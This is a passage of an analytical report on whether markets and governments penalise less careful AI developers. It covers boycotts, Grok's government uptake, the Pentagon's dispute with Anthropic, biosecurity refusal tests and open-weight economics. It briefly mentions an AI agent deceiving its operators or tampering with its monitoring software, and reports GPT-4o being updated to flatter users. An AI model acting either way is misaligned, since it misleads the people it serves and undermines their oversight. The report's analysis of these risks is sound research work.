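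These percentages make the boycott look bigger than it was. Few people delete an app on any given day, so uninstalls can quadruple without much effect on the number of users. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday, but were still only 2% below the previous week's level. Its worldwide mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. By 9 March ChatGPT was back at number one, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026), which attributed Claude's climb to the news cycle.

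Some of the reaction lasted longer. In March, ChatGPT's uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier, and in April they were still 132% higher, according to Sensor Tower figures in Particle.news' *ChatGPT Growth Slows as Uninstalls Surge, Raising Pressure on OpenAI*. An app that has grown a lot will have more uninstalls anyway. By September, ChatGPT had a record 61.35 billion sessions across its website and app, according to an estimate by the research firm Graphite, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have suffered much lasting damage among consumers.

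Claude kept most of its gains. Its share of daily US users rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July, then slipped to 14.4% in August. It's hard to say how much of this growth was a reward for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon. Claude had already been climbing the App Store from 124th place on 28 January, helped by Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Apptopia's March brief attributes the rise largely to a better product and advertising. According to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026), Similarweb also cautioned that politics might not be the only cause.

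Still, advertising alone doesn't seem to explain the jump at the end of February. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, as news of the refusal spread. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, rose only 9% over the same period. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the dispute accounted for much of Claude's increase that weekend.

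Many of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January. Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. That is a loss for OpenAI, but a much smaller one than a cancelled account.

The boycott was at least as much about politics as safety. The QuitGPT campaign started before the Pentagon deal, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. The campaign also objected to federal agencies, including the immigration service, using OpenAI's models. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, while Futurism reports a claim of over 700,000 supporters. Both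 numbers are hard to check. A post by a writer named Bregman, quoted at length in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, also objects to surveillance, killer drones and OpenAI's links to political spending against its critics.

Drones and surveillance are safety issues in a broad sense, but they concern what a developer allows a government to do with its models. A developer could refuse both and still be careless about losing control of a more advanced system. Days before the surge, Anthropic weakened one of its own protections against catastrophe by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports. The new customers came anyway, though they may not have known about the change.

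*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge makes the alignment between Anthropic's mission and its market look more real than critics had assumed. That seems fair when a company's refusal is visible and its opponent is famous. But the surge is weak evidence that consumers would reward something like better security for model weights, and even weaker evidence that they would punish a developer that lags on safety. The boycotters were moving between two of the best-graded developers in the industry. xAI lost some share that March, but the campaign didn't target it.

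### Public worry and actual use

Americans have become more worried about AI without abandoning it. Pew Research Center polling cited in Apptopia's September brief found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found that 71% opposed a data center in their area. In August, US downloads of the top eight chatbots were 28.3% below their March high, and daily users fell 3.9% from July. But excluding Grok, the remaining users spent 6.8% more time on the apps than in July.

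Even if worry caused the whole decline, it would do little to encourage a race to the top. People who distrust AI in general may use every chatbot less, which gives no developer a reason to be safer than its competitors. A reputational penalty requires people to distinguish between developers. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a survey from 17 to 23 February, a few weeks after the Grok scandal and just before Claude's surge, in which 8% of US adults said they used Grok and 6% said they used Claude. The two-point gap may be no more than sampling error, but Claude clearly had no lead in users to match its safety grade.

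Consumers aren't generally stuck with their chatbot, either, and many leave when they have a reason to. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July 2026, from 1.1 million to 181,000. So lock-in can't explain much of Grok's resilience in January.

Users can also force a developer to change its model quickly, though the change doesn't always make the model safer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people so much that many complained they couldn't use it. OpenAI withdrew the harmful update after a week. Later that year, consumer pressure also helped to loosen a precaution. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, other users demanded the old model back, and the company revived it for those who paid. In October, chief executive Sam Altman promised a version with a personality closer to the one people had liked. He said the company had made ChatGPT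 "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

### What people would pay for

Experiments can in principle separate motives that the app figures mix together, because researchers can change one feature of a product and keep the rest the same. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure privacy or trust.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked paying subscribers what they would do if their plan became 25% more expensive, which would add $5 to a $20 subscription. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor and another 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools. Among Claude subscribers, 22.2% said they would switch, but that is only four of 18 people. Zou's respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. If a $5 increase is enough to make a fifth of subscribers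 switch, a privacy failure valued at $11.20 could make more of them switch, provided they hear about it and believe that a rival is better. Both studies rely on hypothetical choices, however, and people may not switch as readily as they say they would.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked participants what they would pay for AI agents that handle tasks such as travel, household management or work. People with greater trust in AI had higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee (odds ratio 1.52). An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of paying to about 60%. But among people who would pay something, trust had no significant association with the amount.

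This would help a leader if safety work made people trust it more. The median monthly amount was $8.99 for workplace help and $5 or less for everything else, so a trusted company might win more subscribers without being able to charge each of them more. But the study measured trust in AI as a whole and didn't vary it experimentally. People who already like AI may be both more trusting and more willing to pay.

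None of these studies measures how much consumers would pay for a developer's precautions against catastrophe. Zou's method could measure this by showing people pairs of assistants that differ in price, quality and the developer's safety grade. People might pay a few dollars extra or nothing, but either result would be much better evidence on premise 2 than another poll about whether AI worries them.

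### Chatbots for teenagers

The people most upset about a companion chatbot are often not its users. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, was popular with teenagers. In October 2025, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with these characters. Parents had already sued the company, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the decision. Users don't seem to have demanded the change. In Pew's February survey, which covered only adults, 7% of those under 30 still used Character.AI, compared with 3% of all adults.

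Meta's general assistant app, Meta AI, also grew despite the jury finding over the company's record on children's safety. It went from 15% of daily US users in June to 18% in July, the largest gain of any app that month according to *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), and in August it passed Gemini to become the second most used chatbot app in the country. Many of its users soon leave, 53% in Apptopia's latest count. But they also spend far less time in it than people spend in other chatbots, so a weak product is a likelier reason for leaving than concern about Meta's safety record.

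A fourteen-year-old who enjoys talking to a chatbot has little reason to cancel it, and her parents may not know about it until something goes wrong. By then they have no subscription to cancel, so they go to a lawyer or a legislator.

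## Whether businesses and governments avoid less safe developers

Companies and government agencies are probably the customers most likely to check how careful an AI developer is. They employ lawyers and security staff, and they can refuse to sign a contract until a supplier answers their questions.

### Grok in the US government

US civilian agencies barely use Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (May 2026) reviewed federal inventories of how agencies used AI in 2025, in which more than 400 entries named a supplier. The table lists Reuters' counts beside the grades in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index.

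| Supplier | Uses in the 2025 inventories | Safety grade, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (including Microsoft Copilot) | 234 | C+ |
| Google | 33 | C |
| Anthropic | 26 | C+ |
| xAI | 3 | D |

xAI comes last in both columns, but safety doesn't explain the rest of the table. Anthropic had the best score of the four and a ninth of OpenAI's uses. OpenAI's total includes Copilot, which many agencies could probably add to Microsoft software they already had. The inventories are also patchy. Many entries leave the supplier blank, agencies disagree about what counts as a use, and most national security work is missing.

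Grok cost each agency 42 cents, but competitors also charged next to nothing. Because Grok had no price advantage, its low uptake is weaker evidence that agencies avoided it than its price alone would suggest.

Timing explains some of the gap. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced the 42-cent deal in September 2025 and described Grok as the final frontier model to join its list, so agencies had only about three months of that year to start using it. But Grok was still struggling to gain federal users the following May. The Agriculture Department was sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP High, a security certification for cloud services that handle sensitive government work, yet three of the department's technology staff told Reuters they weren't aware of anyone there using Grok.

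Officials who gave Reuters a reason for not using Grok mostly cited quality. A Pentagon source said that the more sophisticated engineers at DARPA, the military's research agency, used Claude or Gemini partly because Grok is "just not the best model out there". In April, xAI lost a bid to build a Grok product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to a person familiar with the matter, the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. Those requirements could have concerned security, accuracy or something else.

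Officials at several federal agencies raised concerns about the safety and reliability of xAI's tools, according to GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. This is the best evidence that xAI's carelessness hurt it in Washington. But the concerns don't show that any agency cancelled a purchase, and the Pentagon approved Grok for classified work anyway.

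Companies don't use Grok much either. Netskope, which monitors how its thousands of corporate customers connect to AI models, told Reuters that 2 in every 1,000 users were using Grok, down from a peak of 5. Grok users spent less than half as long on it as ChatGPT users spent on ChatGPT. The figures don't show whether employers blocked Grok or employees just preferred something else, so the low use could be due to a weak product rather than a bad reputation.

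Vineet Jain, who runs the business software company Egnyte, told Reuters that the government's lack of interest suggests Grok lacks security rigor, and that this would be a "red flag" for some corporate buyers. He is guessing at the reason for the lack of interest, but if other executives make the same guess, a developer that fails to win over one group of buyers will have a harder time winning over the next. The markets would then be less separate than premise 1 requires.

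### The Pentagon penalised restrictions

The Pentagon has a $200 million deal with xAI. Early in 2026, just after Grok flooded X with sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would bring Grok into its networks. Branch, of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that this broke the government's own rules, which tell agencies to stop using an AI system when they can't adequately reduce its risks. In May, xAI became one of seven companies with models on the Pentagon's classified networks. A Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff still preferred competitors' tools, so approval didn't necessarily lead to much use.

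Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract of the same size in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and rejected the limits Anthropic sought on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The government did much more than switch from Anthropic to another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February and 3 March. They also told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

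Two courts have since reached different conclusions because the government relied on two different laws. In August, the California court struck down one designation along with the wider bans. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, accepting that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. That ruling supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

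On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going into December 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of military work, but the California judgment barred the government from enforcing the wider bans.

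Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) notes that Lin's order leaves the military free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory in court wouldn't make the Pentagon buy Claude. A developer that insists on limits can therefore lose one of the world's biggest customers. The Pentagon penalized the more careful developer while letting Grok onto its classified networks.

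The Pentagon's defenders see the limits as a defect in the product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military can't plan properly around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a reasonable concern for a buyer, and a less political administration might share it. But the concern doesn't explain why the government also tried to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

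The dispute was also about what the customer could do with the model. The Pentagon had no obvious reason to object to tests for loss of control or better protection against theft, and it might want them. A developer could therefore satisfy the military and still be careful about catastrophic risks. However, Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other developers believe that, they will be more hesitant to adopt any precaution a government might dislike.

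### What institutional buyers check

The certifications that buyers require give some idea of what they check. GSA's deal with xAI offered agencies an upgrade to versions of Grok that meet FedRAMP and Defense Department security standards. Those standards are mainly about whether a service protects the government's data. Meeting them could also make a model's parameters harder to steal, since both kinds of protection require tight control over access to systems. But a developer could meet those standards without testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, or having a plan for controlling a model that deceives its operators.

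Federal guidance on AI is broader. Branch says it requires the systems agencies use to be objective, reliable, safe and subject to ongoing oversight, and requires agencies to assess the risks before deployment and keep evaluating them afterwards. An official could read "safe" to cover catastrophic risks, but Branch's case against Grok rests on sexual images, antisemitic output and conspiracy theories. A broad rule also won't do much if officials don't want to apply it, and agencies went on using Grok after more than thirty public interest groups had warned the White House about it.

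Sellers' advertising supports the same conclusion, since it promotes features that protect the customer. When xAI launched two business versions of Grok in January 2026, it promoted security, privacy and administrative controls, according to Channel Insider's *Grok Goes Enterprise as xAI Targets Business Use* (2026).

One corporate buyer, the payments company Shift4, has publicly explained its choice. Bloomberg's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026) reports that Shift4 decided to phase out ChatGPT in favour of Grok after xAI sent engineers to work in its offices. Shift4's chief executive, quoted by Techzine, said xAI stood out because of the information it can gather from X. Shift4 is not a typical customer, because its founder, Jared Isaacman, is an ally of Musk. Still, it made the change within three months of the image scandal, and kept Claude for coding.

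None of these buyers or sellers mentions protection against catastrophe as a reason to choose a supplier, as one would expect if buyers pay only for safety that benefits them. The questionnaires that purchasing departments send to AI suppliers would be better evidence, especially with records of which answers had led a buyer to reject a supplier.

### xAI wants the leaders' customers

Premise 3, that laggards don't need the people who would penalise them, is hard to defend for xAI in 2026. Before it went public, SpaceX said in a regulatory filing that it expected to make far more money from AI for large organisations than from any of its other businesses. The Bloomberg report describes xAI's client visits as an attempt to take business from OpenAI and Anthropic.

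By July, xAI was promoting Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Musk compared it with Anthropic's Opus models. In October the company opened a programme for firms that help other businesses install Grok or connect it to their software. More than 130 companies had early access, including the consultancies Bain and Booz Allen Hamilton.

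Demand seems to have grown as well. SpaceX's president said that Grok Bot, an AI agent for office tasks, had more than 800,000 weekly paying users in October, twice as many as a month earlier. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *SpaceX联手英伟达等130多家公司，部署并改进Grok AI系统* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg's coverage. Some of those users may be individuals, but the growth suggests that businesses avoided Grok in the spring at least partly because it wasn't good enough, and that the scandal didn't put them off permanently.

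xAI isn't desperate for these customers yet. SpaceX's AI business made a profit in its latest quarter mainly by renting out computing power, and two of the tenants are Google and Anthropic, as Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, points out. The rent gives SpaceX some room to tolerate disappointing sales of Grok. It also means that the best-graded developer in the industry is a paying customer of one with an F. Renting a data center isn't the same as relying on Grok, but Anthropic evidently doesn't refuse to deal with a company because of its safety record.

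### Did xAI become more careful?

xAI released its main model in July 2025 without the safety report that is standard in the industry (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company published a safety policy in August and almost immediately broke it by releasing a coding model, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

| Date | Sales to businesses | Safety practices |
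|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | xAI issues a new safety framework |
| January 2026 | Grok Business and Grok Enterprise launch | |
| March 2026 | Engineers start working in clients' offices | |
| April 2026 | | The report on Grok 4.20 covers misuse and loss of control |
| July 2026 | xAI promotes Grok 4.5 as a work tool | The model's report appears six days after its launch |
| August 2026 | | The report on Grok 4.6 appears |
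| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 launches for coding and office work | LatchBio publishes its tests of Grok 4.6; Grok 4.7 gets new safeguards |
| October 2026 | The partner programme opens | Grok 4.7 starts to refuse fewer hazardous biology requests |

xAI now publishes much more than it did, and outside tests suggest that some of its safeguards improved too. LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological work, gave Grok 4.6 a mixture of routine research tasks and dangerous ones in disguise. In one, somebody had mislabelled a file to conceal a virus. LatchBio found that the version of Grok 4.6 then available did better than any other model it had tested, and much better than earlier versions of the same model.

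The best result so far is still not very good. According to *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Grok 4.6 refused only 59.2% of the disguised dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio combines the two rates into a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low, and Grok 4.6 scored 62.1%.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 three weeks later. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes "an entirely new safeguard stack" and reports a LatchBio score of 62.4%. If that is the same measure as before, the new safeguards improved the result by 0.3 points. The company also reported that only 3.3% of risky requests got through on a hacking test, but it designed that test itself.

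SecureBio, an independent group, has kept testing Grok since the launch. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), it repeatedly gave leading models the same 542 biology questions, some hazardous and some harmless. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous questions in early October and about 80% by early November. SecureBio traced the change to the filters around the model, which a company can adjust at any time without retraining the model. It had seen a similar pattern in Grok 4.20.

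Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions over the same period, but it answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones at the end of October and 56.7% a week later. Grok answered nearly all of the harmless ones, and a drug company could easily prefer it for that reason. xAI acknowledges the trade-off, writing that it considers wrongly refusing useful biological work and helping somebody misuse it "equally serious".

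xAI was probably more careful about biology in late 2026 than it had been a year earlier, although it then reversed some of the improvement. The institute's Summer 2026 grade doesn't reflect the later changes, because its evidence ends on 3 June.

### Were the new customers responsible?

Business customers are a plausible reason for xAI's safeguards. xAI describes the safeguards on the same page that advertises Grok 4.7's prices and coding scores, and says in its biosecurity post that it wants to serve enterprises and research institutions, among others. A consultancy that recommends Grok to clients has its own reputation to protect, so it might want evidence that xAI has changed since January, even if it has no particular interest in pathogens.

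But other causes fit at least as well. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before a California law began to require large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. The law is a simpler explanation for the paperwork than pressure from customers. Several governments were also investigating Grok's images by the time xAI made its bigger push for business sales.

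Better models could account for part of the rest. LatchBio concluded that Grok 4.6 refused dangerous tasks mainly because it reasoned well about what an experiment was for, and that filters contributed little. If so, xAI's work to improve Grok at biology and coding may also have made it better at recognising disguised weapons work, whether or not anyone asked for that.

The changes since October are a small test of these explanations. California's law was still in force and the underlying model was presumably the same, but xAI began to recruit partners and sign up paying users much faster. If those customers had been pressing for stricter protection against biological weapons, Grok's refusals should have held steady or risen. Instead they fell, and Grok answered harmless questions slightly more often. One month of data from one test can't settle the matter, and xAI may simply have been correcting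 oversensitive filters. But the pattern is roughly what one would expect if customers mostly wanted the model to stop refusing them.

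## Developers that give their models away

xAI can tighten or loosen Grok's biology filters from one week to the next because Grok runs on servers that xAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, and users can retrain their copies to refuse less. At least five of the six laggards publish the weights of some of their models: Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

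A reputational penalty usually reaches a developer when a customer hears about a failure and cancels, and the developer loses a fee. A developer that gives its model away loses no money when somebody deletes the download, and may never have known that this person was a user. People who use a product built on the model may not know whose model it is. Meta's newest open licence requires companies to display "Built with Muse" on their products, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, notes that almost nobody complied with similar terms from Meta and from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

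The developer also can't withdraw a bad model. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users for everyone, but if it had published the weights, people could have kept their copies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, so people could keep using it even if every hosting company dropped it. A developer that can't correct a mistake later has a reason to test more carefully beforehand, provided the mistake would harm the developer.

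Developers that give their models away often have little revenue at stake, because they make their money elsewhere. Meta sells advertising, Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a chipmaker can give models away to sell more chips. Governments may also support open models for prestige or as industrial policy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption of cheap Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models.

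Even so, a developer with a bad reputation has several things to lose.

| What is at stake | How a bad reputation could hurt |
|---|---|
| Paid hosting | Businesses that buy access from the developer switch to another model |
| Partnerships | Cloud and hosting companies decline to offer the model |
| Standing among programmers | They build their tools and derivatives on a rival's model |
| Later sales | Buyers who distrust the free model avoid the developer's paid ones |

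### How safety can pay without a reputation to protect

Tsoy's model of suppliers that underinvest in safety illustrates how much depends on the fee. In it, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. When the AI gives bad advice, the agencies bear the whole loss and the provider's reputation doesn't suffer. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides whether to do more training with its own data, and competes for customers.

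Accidents cost an agency b/(k + n^ρ)^β for each unit it sells. Here n and k are the amounts of safety training data that the provider and the agency use, b measures how expensive accidents are, and a higher β means that costs fall faster as data is added. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits an agency's work less well than the agency's own. (When n is 1, the provider has done no extra safety training.)

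A safer model is worth more to the agencies, and the provider gets part of that gain through bargaining. If the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider's profit is mφS − λ(n − 1), where m is the number of agencies, S is what each agency gains from using the model, φ is the provider's bargained share of that gain, and λ is the price of each of the n − 1 units of training data it pays for. S rises with n, so the provider earns more from a safer model even though nobody blames it for accidents.

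The provider may still do too little training. Suppose $60,000 of extra training would save ten agencies $10,000 each, and the provider can negotiate fees that give it half of any savings. The training would save $100,000 in total but raise fees by only $50,000, so the provider doesn't do it. The agencies would be better off paying $6,500 each to have it done. But they negotiate separately, and by then the provider has already decided how much training to do.

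### Without the fee

Tsoy discusses open-weight models only briefly, as a fallback for businesses that are bargaining with a paid provider. In Tsoy's model, this fallback lowers the provider's fee but doesn't change how much the provider spends on safety.

A developer that gave its model away, a case that goes beyond the paper, would have a share φ of zero and a profit of −λ(n − 1). Its best choice would be n = 1, which means no extra safety training.

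The businesses would make up for some of this. Each has a level of protection, k_m, that it would pay for on its own, which is higher when accidents cost the business more and lower when training data is expensive. If the provider supplies less than k_m, the business adds the rest, so its total protection is k_m or n^ρ, whichever is larger.

Suppose k_m is 50. If a paid provider would supply 30, each business would add 20. With a free model, each business adds 49 and is just as well protected, but they all repeat work that one provider could have done once. If the paid provider would supply 80, the businesses would add nothing, so a free model reduces their protection from 80 to 50. Free weights therefore make a travel agency's chatbot less safe only if the paid provider would have done more than the agency would do for itself.

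Tsoy's model covers faults that more training data steadily reduces, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. A catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders, so b in the formula would be close to zero and the agency wouldn't pay for protection. A provider that charged a fee would then have no more reason to prevent a catastrophe than one that gave its model away.

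Real developers of open models often collect some money, so their φ is above zero, though probably small. According to Lambert, companies that use Muse Spark Open and make more than $20 million a month need a separate licence from Meta, and other prominent developers use similar terms to get a share of hosting companies' revenue.

Liability might affect free models more than paid ones. In Tsoy's model, a rule that shifts part of the existing accident costs from the businesses to a paid provider doesn't change anyone's spending on safety, because the provider raises its fee to match. A developer that charges no fee couldn't pass the cost on, so it would have to make the model safer, accept the loss or stop publishing.

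### Businesses that build on open models

Chinese models, most of which have public weights, are heavily used on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to models from many developers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they processed 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use) in the week to 22 November. It was the 30th week in a row in which they processed more tokens than all other models combined. But software agents generate about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, so these figures are a poor measure of how many people or companies chose a Chinese model. They also exclude copies that companies run themselves.

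A September survey for the investment firm Menlo Ventures covered 400 decision-makers at US companies. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, 89% of their companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Kimi received 61% and DeepSeek 15%, while Meta's older Llama models received 7%. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, isn't among the nine developers in the *AI Safety Index*, so the index puts no direct pressure on the developer that received most of the surveyed companies' spending on open models.

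Open models' share rose from 11% to 19% over the year to September. This seems to be a share of tokens, because the same report's growth rates (22.5-fold for open models and 12.1-fold for closed ones) would produce almost exactly that rise. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, so nearly a fifth of the tokens accounted for only about 4% of spending. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) gives the same 4% and adds that the companies that make the models aren't the ones profiting.

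凤凰网 also describes two American customers. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, had been spending more on AI each month than on its staff. In June it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model and cut the cost of running its AI by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made models from Z.ai and Moonshot the default for all its engineers, moved routine work away from OpenAI and Anthropic, and cut its AI spending almost in half. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has also built on a Chinese open model.

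These companies overlap heavily with the leaders' customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses business spending records to track payments to platforms that serve many models, including open and Chinese ones. In June, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for such a platform, and Fortune (2026) reports that the share rose to 6.1% in July. Of the businesses on these platforms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 96.4% paid Anthropic or OpenAI. The platforms are an imperfect proxy for the use of open models, since they offer closed models as well.

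Premise 1 therefore looks false for the American businesses that use open models. Premise 2 looks more plausible, because many of these customers buy from the best-graded developer and still use laggards' models for some of their work. That doesn't prove they are indifferent to safety. Lindy replaced a leader's model with a laggard's, but it saved so much money that even a buyer fairly concerned about safety might have done the same. A test with two models that cost about the same would be more informative.

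### What a company's own servers and filters leave out

Businesses choose open models mainly for price and control. Fortune mentions lower costs, more freedom to adapt the model, and more assurance that a developer isn't using their data to train a competing product. A company that runs a model on its own servers is well protected against such use of its data, and it can also add filters to block offensive or irrelevant answers.

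It is unclear how many businesses do this. Menlo's survey found that only 10% of AI developers gave models further training, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Most therefore seem to use a model much as its developer released it, perhaps with added filters. Meta recommends additional guardrails for Muse Spark Open, but it can't check whether a company has installed them.

Filters mainly protect the company that uses them and its customers. A bank can stop its chatbot from discussing viruses, but somebody who wants to make a weapon can download the same model and run it without the bank's filter. Precautions against that kind of misuse have to be in the model's weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training so that it would resist misuse without filters, although further training can often undo such training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot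 did with hacking material for one Kimi model, may be harder to reverse.

Local hosting doesn't make the model trustworthy, either. An AI agent running on a company's own servers can still deceive the people who run it or tamper with the software that monitors it. The company has a reason to watch for this because it would suffer some of the damage. But it has much less reason to worry about what other people's copies of the model do, and nobody can switch all of those off.

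### Mistral and Meta

Mistral finished last in the Summer 2026 index and has complained that the index penalises open models. Such a penalty would explain only part of its result, because Meta also publishes its weights and rose from sixth to fourth.

| Domain, Summer 2026 | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | D- | F |
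| Safety frameworks | C- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D | D- | D- |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms, so a developer that publishes its weights can score above an F in that category. The Future of Life Institute advised Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. It also said the company's leaders consistently downplay the risks from advanced AI and at times dismiss them. Mistral could publish a safety framework and still release its models' weights.

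Mistral, a European company that sells to businesses, also counts against the idea that business customers make a developer careful. Its customers may believe their own filters are enough, or they may want a European supplier and have few to choose from. Lambert observes that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. If so, Mistral's location gives it an advantage unrelated to its safety practices.

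Mistral doesn't have many American customers to lose. By Menlo's figures, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Llama take about 97% of US companies' spending on open models, leaving about 3% for all others, including Mistral. This is probably because Mistral's models are weak. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than the best Western ones before October.

Meta no longer publishes its strongest models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family, and kept the weights private. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, the company wouldn't say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

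Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Lambert thinks it is probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. A few days earlier, Meta had announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, but kept both closed. Mistral may also be moving toward closed models, since it had announced Mistral Large 4 by mid-October without releasing the weights.

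Meta's rise in the index is therefore poor evidence that reputational pressure works on developers that give their best models away. Muse Spark was still closed when the institute gathered its evidence. The switch to a closed model might even help explain the rise, because a company that sells access to its best models has more customers to lose.

### What prompted Meta's new framework

Meta wrote its first safety framework in line with the Seoul pledge, which it had signed in May 2024. The company announced a fuller version on 8 April 2026, the same day it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* attributes the update to the growing importance of reliability, security and user protections as AI becomes more capable and personal.

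The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the risks it covers. It focuses on people losing the ability to judge whether a system is safe before they release it, or to monitor what it does afterwards. Meta also promises to report on the risks of each advanced model, closed or open, and to update the report if it later publishes a closed model's weights.

The timing suggests that Meta updated its framework mainly because of a new model and new laws. The update was one of several frameworks published as legal deadlines approached, and California can fine companies up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on frameworks, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). There is no sign that Meta had lost a customer over the old version.

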